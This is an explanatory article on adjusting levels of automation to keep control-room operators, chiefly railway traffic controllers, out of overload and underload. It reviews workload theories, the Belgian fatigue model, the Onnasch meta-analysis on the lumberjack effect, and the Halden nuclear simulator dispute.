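# Adjusting automation levels to keep operators from overload and underload

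## Control rooms, levels of automation and mental workload

In a control room, a few operators run a railway, a stretch of airspace or a chemical plant from a distance, using screens to monitor it and send commands. Software now does much of this work. During a shift, it can take over tasks to prevent overload, a workload so high that operators delay tasks, drop them or do them worse. It can also return tasks to prevent underload, a workload so low that operators' attention drifts and they respond late or poorly when needed. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have developed this approach since the 1980s.

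### A traffic controller's shift

A traffic controller (a signaller in Britain, a dispatcher in some other countries) sets the routes that trains take through an area and keeps the trains apart. At many modern British workstations, automatic route setting handles most of the routine work. *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (Balfe, 2010) describes how it works. Each day the software downloads the timetable for its area, and as a train arrives it sets the signals and points ahead of it. It also checks all the trains present for pairs that conflict because they need the same track, in the same or opposite directions, or lines that cross. For each pair, it uses the trains' priority, current delay and later movements to calculate which train would cause the least delay by going first, and lets that train through.

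On a quiet morning, the controller mostly watches. A few trains have no complete timetable in the database. The screen shows these in pink, and the controller routes them by hand. The controller can also take any other train out of the automatic system to keep control of it.

When a platform at a busy station closes, the controller has to work out what has happened before acting. Thomas-Friedrich, Michaelsen and Grippenkoven describe the same order of work in Germany in *Optimizing Rail Signaler Disruption Management in the German Railway System*. Telephone calls come in, and the controller puts reminders on the signals around the platform. These electronic markers stop the software from setting routes there. Every train booked into the closed platform needs another platform, and somebody has to decide which trains wait. The waiting trains then delay others.

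In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson simulated a platform closure on a training simulator in London. Six experienced controllers rated their workload aloud every two minutes on a nine-point scale, and the platform closed after 15 minutes. The average rating rose from 1.77 to 3.69 with automatic route setting, and from 4.40 to 5.52 when the same controllers set every route by hand. Workload stayed lower throughout with automatic route setting, but it rose more sharply because the controllers went from watching to intervening within minutes. The experimenters limited telephone calls so that these would not mask the effect of the automation, and a real disruption probably adds more work than the simulated one. The sample was small, though all the controllers knew this area and software from daily work.

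### Mental workload and task demand

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and processing capacity that the work takes up at a given time. Task demand is what the work requires regardless of who does it, such as the number of trains, conflicts and minutes involved. Some researchers treat the two as the same. *Mental Versus Physical Workload*, in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, describes both this view and another, in which workload arises from the interaction between task requirements and a person's capabilities.

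For control rooms the second view is more useful, because the same demand can load two people very differently. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives an example from process plants. An experienced operator brings the process to a new level smoothly with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced operator overshoots and makes more work for themselves with each correction as the output swings around the target.

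Workload also includes mental work that observers can't see. In the London experiment, controllers who set all routes by hand did not use the trackerball more after the platform closed, but the extra mental work raised their workload ratings by more than a point.

There is no agreed definition. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, surveyed the field, and Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, report that this survey turned up 68 different ones. Some stress the load that comes in from the task, some the operator's effort and some the resulting performance. One that lends itself to calculation comes from the psychologist Christopher Wickens:

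workload = time required ÷ time available

Suppose six trains need new routes within four minutes and each takes the controller 30 seconds. The work requires 180 of the 240 seconds available, a ratio of 0.75. Two telephone calls of 45 seconds each bring it to 270 seconds and the ratio to about 1.13, and now something has to wait. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

The ratio is too simple because it treats the operator as doing one thing at a time. Wickens's own multiple resource theory holds that people have several limited pools of attention, and that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pool. Babaei and colleagues give the example of a driver, who can listen to directions more easily than read them because reading means looking away from the road. Similarly, a controller watching a busy screen should cope better with a spoken message than a written one, although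 both take time.

### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

An operator with spare capacity may still not know what is going on. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. A traffic controller may see that a freight train is running nine minutes late, realise that it will now meet an express at the junction, and predict that the express will lose its platform. A controller who sees only the delay has little basis for deciding what to do.

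Operators need time to build a picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over from automation at short notice lacks that time and has to act on minimal information.

Someone in that position is out of the loop, meaning they have lost track of an automated process and are slow to take it over. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the US scientific advisory body, names three sources of the problem: people monitor badly or trust the automation too much or too little, the system gives them poor feedback, and they become less engaged as it does more. Automatic route setting has the feedback problem because, according to Balfe, the software carries out each decision as soon as it makes it, so it has no plan to show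 the controller in advance.

### Levels of automation

A level of automation describes how much of a task the system does by itself, from none to all. For example, when two trains approach a junction together and one must wait, the level describes how much of the decision about which train waits is left to the system. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in 1978.

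At level 1 the controller decides the order with no help from the software. At level 5 the software picks an order and carries it out if the controller approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the controller objects within a limited time. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the controller. The levels in between differ mostly in how many options the software offers, or whether it tells the controller afterwards what it did.

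Automatic route setting falls between levels 6 and 10. The software sets routes without the controller's approval, and each route appears on the controller's screen once it is set. A controller who disagrees with a route in advance can place a reminder on the signal. Reminders were designed as a safety device, but controllers often use them to influence the software.

The scale is mainly about who decides. It has little to say about the work that comes before a decision, such as collecting and interpreting information, and in a control room that can be most of the work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation:

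- Acquiring information. At a low level the system helps to gather data. At a high level it filters them, so that the operator no longer sees everything.
- Analysing information. The system may project a trend forward or, at a higher level, combine several inputs into a single value.
- Choosing an action. The level rises as the system narrows down the options.
- Acting. The level depends on how much of the physical execution the system takes over.

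Balfe and colleagues applied the stages to setting a route for one train. They compared manual working, automatic route setting and a simpler aid called auto-routes. With auto-routes, the controller fixes a path in advance and the software sends every arriving train along it.

| Stage | Manual | Auto-routes | Automatic route setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring: locate and identify the train | Software | Software | Software |
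| Analysing: recognise the train; check its route, timing and conflicts | Controller | Software recognises the train; controller does the checks | Software |
| Choosing: decide the route and when to set it; check that it is safe | Controller decides; software checks safety | Controller decides the route; software does the timing and the safety check | Software |
| Acting: set the route | Controller | Software | Software |

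Even the "manual" column includes a good deal of automation. The software finds and identifies the trains, and a safety mechanism called the interlocking prevents the controller from setting conflicting routes.

The table also shows why "more automation" is ambiguous. A railway that wants to relieve its manual controllers could give them auto-routes. These save a lot of clicking, but the controller must still notice the one train that needs a different path, cancel the auto-route and set another. Or the railway could install a display that predicts conflicts ten minutes ahead, which automates analysis but leaves every action to the controller. The display would rank very low on the ten-level scale because it neither proposes nor makes decisions, yet it might be more valuable than auto-routes during a disruption. To compare whole systems, researchers use the degree of automation, a combined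 measure that rises with the level of automation and with how far it extends from gathering information towards deciding and acting.

The National Academies report that critics of scales of automation levels say the scales lack a scientific basis, assume a fixed division of labour and treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. Defenders reply that a level need not be fixed, and that designers have to decide who does what in any case. The first reply seems right, and adjusting automation during work depends on being able to change the level.

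### Static, adaptable and adaptive automation

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, distinguishes three arrangements. In static automation, the designer fixes the division of work for all conditions. The review's example is an ordinary autopilot, which the pilot can switch on or off but which does not respond to how busy the pilot is. In adaptable automation, the operator changes the level during work, for instance by giving the system more to do before a demanding phase of flight. In adaptive automation, the system changes the level, raising it when it detects that the pilot has too much to do and lowering it when the pilot has too little.

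The border between static and adaptable automation is not sharp, since even an on-off switch lets the operator choose between two levels. Automatic route setting, for example, does not respond to the controller's workload, but it is adaptable to the extent that the controller can remove individual trains from it and put them back. One of the main disputes in the field is whether the operator or the system should change the level. Operators who change it themselves can prepare for the change, but they may be too busy to make it when it would help most.

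### From Bainbridge to adaptive aiding

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) is the usual starting point for this line of research. She defined irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. Designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, and then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. Meanwhile the operator loses practice. When the automation fails, something is probably wrong with the process too, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply the term to any solution that increases the problem it should reduce, including training and procedures.

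Two of her suggestions point towards adjustable automation. One was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift to keep up their skills. She recommended simulators for readers who found this laughable. The other suggestion was that computers might assist the operator when task loads are high.

In 1988, W. B. Rouse generalized that second suggestion as adaptive aiding. According to *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, he proposed that a system should help only when human performance needs support to meet operational requirements. That definition concerns people who are struggling, but later work on adaptive automation also took up Bainbridge's other suggestion. The National Academies describe research on inserting periods of manual work into automated tasks to keep operators engaged and in practice.

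### The adjustment loop

Adjusting automation to workload takes five steps, repeated for as long as the work lasts. In adaptive automation the system carries out all five, while in adaptable automation the operator does at least the first three, often without noticing. Doing them takes up some of the attention that the adjustment is supposed to free.

1. Estimate the workload. The estimate can come from the traffic, from the operator's performance, from a model of the operator, or from bodily signals such as heart activity and eye movements.

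2. Compare the estimate with limits. An upper limit guards against overload and a lower one against underload. Crossing a limit is one kind of trigger, the measured or predicted condition that starts a change of level; a critical event such as the platform closure can be another. Young, Brookhuis and colleagues (2015), in *State Of Science*, call the points at which operators approach or exceed their tolerances "redlines", and count putting numbers on them among the field's open challenges.

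3. Choose the tasks to move. After the platform closure, software could go on routing trains on the unaffected lines while the controller deals with those that need a new platform. Moving the wrong stage of a task may free the controller's hands and leave the thinking as it was.

4. Transfer the tasks. For a moment it may be unclear who is responsible for what, and both sides may act or neither. Vogl and colleagues recommend clear signals of when and why control changes hands.

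5. Check the effect. Help does not always reduce work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well. If the workload has not moved back within its limits, the choice of tasks was wrong, or the estimate was.

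## Why too much and too little work both lead to errors

An upper limit on workload is easy to justify because operators with too much to do run out of time. It is harder to justify a lower limit, since operators with little to do have time to spare and should, if anything, make fewer mistakes.

A single change can push one group of workers towards underload and another towards overload. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) covers automatic train operation, in which software drives the train while a driver stays in the cab. A desk study of the Swedish case found that drivers would shift towards monitoring and be more exposed to underload, fatigue and boredom. In a Dutch simulation, traffic controllers' workload rose because the information from the automated trains did not fit the functions and procedures of the existing traffic management system.

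### Overload as a shortage of time

When work requires more time than is available, some of it has to wait. In a hypothetical example, a controller's routine work fills 30 seconds of every minute. A platform then closes, and the disruption adds 45 seconds of work per minute for ten minutes. The controller now receives 75 seconds of work each minute but can do only 60, so the backlog grows by 15 seconds a minute and reaches 150 seconds after ten minutes.

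When the disruption ends, the controller still has a backlog. Routine work leaves 30 seconds of each minute to work through it, so catching up takes another five minutes. If the controller handles tasks in the order they arrive, a task that arrives at the end of the tenth minute waits two and a half minutes. A train that needs its route within two minutes will stop at a red signal.

Most controllers would do the urgent tasks first rather than work through the queue in order. Suppose that logging delays and updating passenger announcements account for 20 of the 75 seconds of work that arrive each minute. A controller who leaves those tasks until last has 55 seconds of urgent work per minute, so the trains no longer wait. That leaves 5 seconds a minute for logging and announcements, so after ten minutes the backlog is 150 seconds, the same as before, but it consists of work that can wait.

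Shedding secondary tasks in this way is sensible, but the controller has to judge what is secondary while short of time. Looking ahead at the rest of the area is the easiest task to drop because nobody calls to complain when it isn't done. The controller then loses situation awareness, and the resulting error may come ten minutes later, somewhere unrelated to the platform.

Real work also arrives unevenly, so queues form well before the ratio of time required to time available reaches 1. The simplest model in queueing theory has one operator who handles tasks one at a time, with tasks that arrive at random and vary randomly in length. In that model:

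average wait = average task time × ratio ÷ (1 − ratio)

With tasks of 30 seconds on average, the average wait is 30 seconds at a ratio of 0.5, two minutes at 0.8 and four and a half minutes at 0.9. An upper limit should therefore be some way below 1. US air traffic control has used such a limit for staffing. The National Academies' *Converting Task Load into Positions to Traffic* describes a threshold for the total time a lead controller spends on tasks, above which an associate controller should help. The model behind it covers only some of the lead controller's tasks, so its developers had to find ways to base staffing decisions on a partial figure.

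The psychologist Harold Pashler's model falls between the queue, in which the operator does one thing at a time, and multiple resource theory, in which the operator can do more than one. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes his model as one in which choosing a response, a stage of every task, takes up all of the operator's resources. People can see one thing while doing another, but they choose responses one after the other. The main evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which two signals follow each other closely and people respond late to the second. The closer the signals, the longer the delay.

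If Pashler is right, a spoken message in a control room frees the controller's eyes but does not shorten the queue of decisions. Both theories could hold for different parts of the job, and handling a disruption mostly involves making decisions.

### Explanations of underload

A shortage of time cannot explain the errors operators make on a quiet night, when they have little to do. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists boredom, loss of situation awareness and reduced alertness as effects of underload, and gives control room operators on night shifts as an example. Researchers disagree about what causes these effects.

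The oldest account comes from research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the session went on, and much of the increase came within the first half hour. The traditional explanation is that such a task gives people too little to do, so their arousal, meaning their physical and mental alertness, drops.

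Grier et al. (2003) describe evidence against the view that vigilance tasks are undemanding. People who have just done one give it high scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on perceived workload. The alternative view is that continuous watching uses up attention faster than people can restore it, so a person who looks idle may be working hard.

A third explanation is that monitoring becomes routine and the operator's mind wanders, so they miss signals while looking at the screen. Grier et al. tested this "mindlessness" account with two versions of a vigilance task. In the usual version, people pressed a button when they saw a rare signal. In the other, they pressed it for every ordinary event and held back when the rare signal came, which should make pressing automatic and encourage the mind to drift. Detection declined over time in both versions, and people reported equally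 high workload and stress. Grier et al. concluded that vigilance takes effort and is not mindless.

The ratings are strong evidence against simple underarousal but weaker evidence against mind wandering. People who repeatedly notice their thoughts drifting and refocus may well call the task tiring, and a questionnaire at the end can't distinguish this from constant effort.

Vigilance tasks may not closely resemble work in control rooms. In the London experiment, controllers who supervised automatic route setting rated their workload very low before the platform closed. They did not find watching demanding, at least for a quarter of an hour, and they trusted software they used every day. A 1980 review in the FAA's *Office of Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports* may explain the difference. It found no support for the belief that monotony alone causes stress, but suggested that monotony could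 be very stressful for air traffic controllers who had to stay highly alert because they lacked confidence in an automated system. On this view, whether a controller finds a quiet screen restful or exhausting depends on whether they think they need to check the software.

### Malleable attentional resources

All three accounts take a person's attentional capacity as given. But in *Malleable attentional resources theory* (2002), Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed that capacity changes with the demands of the task. When automation takes over most of a job, the operator's capacity shrinks to fit what is left. If the automation then fails, the full job returns at once and exceeds the reduced capacity, even though the operator could have managed it before the automation took over.

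*Attention and automation*, a companion review by the same authors, argues that underload can do at least as much harm as overload, and that few researchers had tried to explain why. It concludes that reducing an already manageable workload is not necessarily an improvement.

Young and Stanton tested the theory in a driving simulator with four levels of vehicle automation. While driving, people also worked on a secondary task, which measures spare attention because they get more of it done when driving takes up less. Workload on this measure clearly fell with some levels of automation. The experimenters also recorded eye movements to calculate how much of the secondary task drivers completed for each second they spent looking at it.

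In another invented example, a driver with no automation gives 20 correct answers in 40 seconds of looking, and a driver with a lot of automation gives 40 in 100 seconds. The second driver gives twice as many correct answers, so the driving has become easier. But the rate has dropped from 0.5 to 0.4 correct answers per second, and it should stay the same if capacity is fixed. Young and Stanton found that the rate fell along with workload and took this as a sign of shrinking capacity.

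A more mundane explanation for the drop is that drivers with plenty of time have no reason to hurry, so they may look at each item for longer than they need to. In that case, the rate measures their pace, and their capacity may be intact. To distinguish between reduced capacity and a slower pace, an experimenter would have to raise demand suddenly and see whether motivated people can immediately perform at full capacity. Research on workload history, the effect of earlier workload on present performance, comes close to this test. According to *Does What We See Shape History?*, changes in demand can harm performance after a delay, but the findings on how this happens are inconsistent. Malleable capacity remains plausible, but the evidence for it is one suggestive experiment.

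What a control room should do on a quiet night depends on which account is right. If capacity shrinks for lack of demand, giving operators work should restore it, which would support returning some trains to manual control. If watching exhausts people, extra work could make things worse and a break would help more. If their minds wander, they need work that holds their attention rather than a trivial chore. An operator who has spent three hours watching a screen may suffer from all three problems at once, and researchers have not established how much each contributes.

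### The inverted U

Textbooks often describe both extremes with one curve, usually called the Yerkes–Dodson law. The curve is an upside-down U, with performance poor when workload is low, best somewhere in the middle, and poor again when workload is high. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (2025) applies the law to the stress and performance of air traffic controllers.

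The idea that people perform best at a medium workload traces back to an experiment on learning in mice. In 1908 Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose a white box over a black one by giving them an electric shock for a wrong choice. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, stronger shocks made the mice learn faster. When the difference was slight, the mice learned fastest with medium shocks. Later psychologists replaced shock strength with arousal, and others replaced arousal with stress or workload. They kept the inverted-U curve, in which performance peaks at a medium level, although the evidence for it was weaker after these substitutions.

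The curve showing that performance peaks at moderate workload is a reasonable description. *Human Performance in Rail* (Fowler, 2023), a thesis on railway signallers, accepts from earlier research that people make more errors when workload is too high or too low. But the curve doesn't explain why. Performance falls at high workload because tasks queue up, while fading alertness, exhaustion, mind wandering or shrinking capacity could each explain the fall at low workload. The curve also doesn't specify where the peak lies, so almost any result can be made to fit it afterwards, because poor performance at a given workload can be placed on either side of the peak.

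Because overload and underload both lead to errors, it is hard to adjust automation based on an operator's performance alone. An operator who starts responding slowly may have too much to do or too little, and these problems need opposite remedies. If the software detects only the slow responses and takes over more work, it will make matters worse for an operator who has too little to do.

Fowler also notes that the range between the extremes is poorly defined, although operators spend much of their time there. The thesis discusses a 1996 model by the Dutch psychologist Dick de Waard, in which the top of the performance curve is flat. Towards either end of this plateau, people maintain their performance by trying harder, and it drops only when extra effort is no longer enough. If the model is right, a drop in performance is a late sign of trouble, because an operator near the edge of the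 plateau makes no more errors than one in the middle but has less capacity for extra effort.

The curve also leaves out time, so it gives the same performance for a given workload in the first hour of a shift as in the eighth.

### The Belgian model of workload and fatigue

In *Workload Dynamics in Safety-Critical Monitoring Roles* (2025), Ning-Yuan Liu, Konstantinos Triantis and Bart Roets built a simulation model of how workload affects human error over time. They calibrated it on operational data from traffic controllers at Infrabel, which runs Belgium's railway infrastructure. The model uses system dynamics, a method that represents a system as stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains away, like water in a bath, and a flow is the rate at which it does so. Feedback occurs when the level of a stock affects its own flow.

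The model first compares the controller's workload with an upper and a lower threshold. The range between them is the comfort zone. *Enhancing Safety in Critical Monitoring Systems* (Liu, 2024), the dissertation from which this work comes, links too much work to errors through stress and too little work to errors through boredom.

Fatigue is the stock in the model. *Fatigue dynamics in safety-critical monitoring roles*, which presents an earlier version of the model, describes how fatigue builds up while workload is outside the comfort zone and narrows that zone from both sides. A workload that was slightly too low is then further below the lower threshold, so fatigue builds up faster and the zone narrows further. In system dynamics, this is a reinforcing loop, because each turn strengthens the next.

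This sketch illustrates the loop with invented numbers and simplified equations, and it leaves out recovery. Workload is the fraction of time the controller is busy, and fatigue starts at zero.

- lower threshold = 0.30 + 0.02 × fatigue
- upper threshold = 0.80 − 0.02 × fatigue
- fatigue added per hour = 10 × distance outside the comfort zone

On a quiet night, a controller is busy 20% of the time, a workload of 0.20.

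| Hours into the shift | Fatigue | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Distance below the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The workload stays constant, yet after four hours the controller is twice as far outside the comfort zone as at the start. Then a train breaks down and the workload jumps to 0.75. This would have been inside the zone at the start of the shift, when the controller was rested, but after four quiet hours it is above the upper threshold and the controller is overloaded.

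Too little work early in a shift can lead to overload later, because the same accumulated fatigue shifts both the underload and overload thresholds. An inverted-U model with a fixed peak doesn't account for this. Malleable resources theory also predicts that a quiet spell weakens an operator's response to an emergency, but it makes a different prediction about recovery. If capacity follows demand, as the theory holds, a period of busier work should return the operator to normal. If fatigue is the cause, the operator needs rest, and the busy period may make the problem worse.

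*Modelling the dynamics of mental workload and fatigue in safety-critical monitoring roles* presents a 2022 version of the model, in which 85–86% of simulated work-hours in morning and afternoon shifts fell within the comfort range, compared with 59% in night shifts. The night figure was lower because operators spent many hours underloaded, which led to accumulated fatigue and boredom and made the comfort range shrink faster.

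These percentages come from the simulation; nobody asked the controllers whether they were comfortable. The gap between day and night comes partly from the recorded low workload at night and partly from the assumption that fatigue narrows the range, so it should be smaller without that assumption.

The 2025 paper reports that the operational data support the feedback mechanism between workload and error, that the calibration quantified both thresholds, and that higher fatigue narrows the comfort zone. It suggests that managers could use the model to estimate the probability of errors for a given distribution of workload, and to plan schedules. A workload forecast could serve as an input, since *Explainable real-time predictive analytics on employee workload in digital railway control rooms* (Sobrie, Verschelde and Roets, 2024) predicts workload in the same control rooms from logged data.

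Thresholds calibrated in Belgium probably won't carry over unchanged to other control rooms. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) says that workload patterns and monitoring quality in air traffic control are likely to differ between towers, approach control and en route centres. Controllers also differ. The researchers who built the Belgian model used the data to estimate how sensitive individuals are to changing workload, which suggests that a single pair of thresholds would be wrong for many controllers in the same room.

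### What recorded errors can show about cause

Researchers calibrate a model by adjusting its unknown quantities, such as the thresholds, until its output matches the records as closely as possible. A good match shows that the proposed mechanism could have produced the errors, but other mechanisms might match the records equally well. A bad match would count against the mechanism, though this test is fairly lenient when the model has several adjustable quantities.

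Time of day is the most serious rival explanation for errors attributed to underload. Night shifts have little traffic and fall when the body is set for sleep, so underload and sleepiness occur together. Roets and Folkard, in *Assessing railway traffic controller safety*, developed a risk index for staff rosters and checked it against close to 8 million working hours at Belgian control centres between 2013 and 2018. Safety-critical errors were significantly associated with higher values of the index, and more severe errors with a further increase. A roster-based index can therefore account for some of the errors that analysts using a workload model might attribute to boredom. The two explanations are compatible, and sleepiness may make a dull hour dangerous. But a calibration that leaves out the body clock will tend to overstate the effect of underload.

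Another difficulty is choosing whether to count errors per hour or per train. In an analysis of the daily rhythm of errors in Belgium, Roets corrected for traffic volume because more trains mean more opportunities for error. This correction is reasonable, but it can reverse the result. For example, if there were two errors during a set of night hours with 1,000 trains and six during the same number of day hours with 6,000 trains, the night would have a third as many errors per hour but twice as many per train. The rate per train is the better measure if errors happen when controllers act, but the rate per hour may be better if errors happen because attention lapses while nothing is going on. The choice can determine whether the data show the left-hand side of the inverted U.

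Records also miss errors that had no consequences. A controller who overlooks a conflict at three in the morning may cause no disruption because the second train is late or does not exist, while the same lapse at eight would stop several trains and lead to a report. Underload may therefore cause more lapses than are recorded. *Flight to the Future* cites studies that found air traffic controllers made errors in traffic of moderate or lower complexity, which is one reason it treats underload and overload together. But controllers handle moderate traffic most of the time, so a large number of errors there does not by itself mean that such traffic is risky.

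Errors can also raise workload in the same hour, because they create telephone calls, reports and trains in the wrong place. Controllers decide how much to leave to the software, and they may decide differently when they are tired or busy. Liu, Triantis and Roets (2024), in *The Relationships among Workload, Automation Reliance, and Human Errors*, found that controllers' use of automation in Belgian control centres was also related to errors. A model of workload alone cannot separate the influence of workload from that of automation use.

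Still, the Belgian data give some independent support to the idea that low workload harms performance. In a separate part of the dissertation, Liu reports that controllers performed better as workload increased, up to a threshold. If only overload harmed performance, they should have performed best at the lowest workload. Time of day could explain some of this, since the quietest hours are mostly at night.

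An experiment could separate the effects of underload from those of the body clock. On randomly chosen quiet nights, a railway could have some controllers route part of the traffic by hand while others leave it to the software. Both groups would work at the same hours with the same traffic, so if the first group did better, underload would be a cause of the difference, not the body clock. Recorded errors are too rare to compare unless the trial ran for a very long time, so the experimenters would have to measure something more frequent, such as how quickly controllers notice a harmless test message.

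## What is gained and lost when the level is fixed

The case for varying the level of automation rests on evidence that no single level is best at all times, because the automation that helps operators most while it works also tends to leave them less prepared for when it fails.

### Eighteen experiments combined

Most of this evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. It pooled the results of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

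Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation, starting with 0 for manual work. On a railway, manual working would rank 0, auto-routes 1 and automatic route setting 2. A system with a high level of automation at an early stage can't be ranked against one with a low level at a later stage, but none of the 18 experiments included such a pair.

The researchers then ranked the results in the same way. Two systems got different ranks if the experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them, and tied ranks if it had not. To compare the two rankings they used Kendall's tau, which without ties is:

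tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ number of pairs

Three systems make three pairs. If performance improves with every step up in automation, the more automated system performs better in all three pairs, and tau is 1. If the top two systems swap places in performance, the more automated system performs better in two pairs and worse in one, and tau is 0.33. A tau of −1 means that performance gets worse with every step.

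| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Rose with more automation | No clear relation | Fell with more automation | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Performance on a second task meanwhile | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Workload as rated by the operator | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.29 |
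| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.34 |

The gain in routine performance is the best-supported result. The reduction in workload is less certain, even though the software does more of the work. In two experiments, rated workload rose with the degree of automation, and the average effect on workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Ranks also discard the size of an effect. A delay of one second and a delay of one minute count the same if both are significant, and a real difference in a small experiment can count as a tie. Onnasch and her colleagues used ranks because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. The table therefore shows the direction of each effect, but a designer can't use it to estimate how many seconds of delay a higher level will add after a failure.

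### The lumberjack effect

More automation improves performance and eases workload while it works, but makes things worse when it fails. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

Software that sets routes frees some of the traffic controller's attention for telephone calls or another part of the area. The controller then checks the trains the software is handling less often, and knows less about where they are and which of them will meet. This does no harm as long as the software works. When it stops, the controller is out of the loop, and the more the software was doing, the more the controller has to find out.

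Making decisions may help operators keep track of a situation more than watching does. People remember material better when they have produced it themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. A rail controller who has just decided that a freight train should wait knows where the train is and why it is waiting, but may know neither if software made the decision.

Onnasch and her colleagues examined the six experiments in their meta-analysis that compared automation of information with automation that also helped to choose an action. The average tau for routine performance was higher in these experiments, at 0.68, and the average for performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. They concluded that the risk grows most when automation goes from analysing information to helping choose an action, and recommended keeping operators involved in decisions wherever recovery from failure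 is a serious concern. The reasoning is plausible, but the −0.90 is a weak basis for a design rule because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin group behind the meta-analysis.

They also found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without any loss, which counts against the common advice that a medium level is best. How much the loss matters depends on how often the automation fails, since the expected harm is the harm from a failure multiplied by its probability. A railway whose software fails once a year might reasonably accept slow recovery in exchange for better daily performance. Slow recovery would be harder to accept if the failure could cause a collision, though a railway's interlocking guards against much of that risk.

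### Nuclear operators in realistic simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that these four gave little support to the pattern. Military personnel working outside their own field did worse at routine work with more automation. A second military group and a group of air traffic controllers showed no effect, and only airline pilots did better.

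The gap in the evidence is wider for performance after the automation breaks down. Of the four experiments, only the one with air traffic controllers measured this, so the meta-analysis contains a single test of whether professionals recover worse from a breakdown when more is automated. In that test, the degree of automation made no difference.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four studies from the Halden Reactor Project, an international programme on nuclear safety. In one study, software took over parts of the written procedures that operators follow step by step. Routine work became more efficient with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but performance after failures, situation awareness and workload stayed the same. The participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone.

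A second experiment used licensed crews in a full-scale simulator and became the centre of the dispute. The crews worked with four degrees of procedure automation, starting from manual. They first tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One of these failed and left a relief valve stuck open. A disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown followed, and the faulty valve caused trouble again in both. Each time, the crew had to close another valve quickly to stop the plant from losing coolant.

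Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported that the degree of automation had no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. Situation awareness increased with more automation, contrary to the prediction. They advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. A valve in the plant failed, while the software that helped with the procedures kept working. Good support software might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but this would be little evidence of what happens when the software itself is wrong. They also objected to the measure of awareness. After each scenario the operators rated how important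 various plant parameters had been, and the experimenters scored their agreement with experts, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

They also objected that the study had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and that it did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown a trade-off. Their last objection was that the operators had reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, a result that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down.

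In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios, giving the analysis a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They also noted that the meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures of awareness, such as counts of operators' errors. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't make their own measure any better at capturing what the crews knew at a given moment.

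The extra data weaken the objection about statistical power, but the objection about what failed seems stronger. The broken valve kept the procedure software from going on to its next step, so the crews lost some of its help. Operators can tell that something is wrong when software stops, but if it carries on and misses a conflict, there is no such sign, and an operator who has stopped checking will find out late. On a railway, a train shown in pink is an obvious gap in automatic route setting, whereas a poor choice about which train goes first looks like any other route on the screen.

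Expertise may also explain part of the difference. Licensed operators know their plant thoroughly and work in crews, so someone else may notice what one of them has missed. A student with a few hours' training relies only on the understanding built up during the session, and loses more when automation interrupts it. This has hardly been tested, although Balfe and colleagues compared three levels of signalling automation in a study of real traffic controllers.

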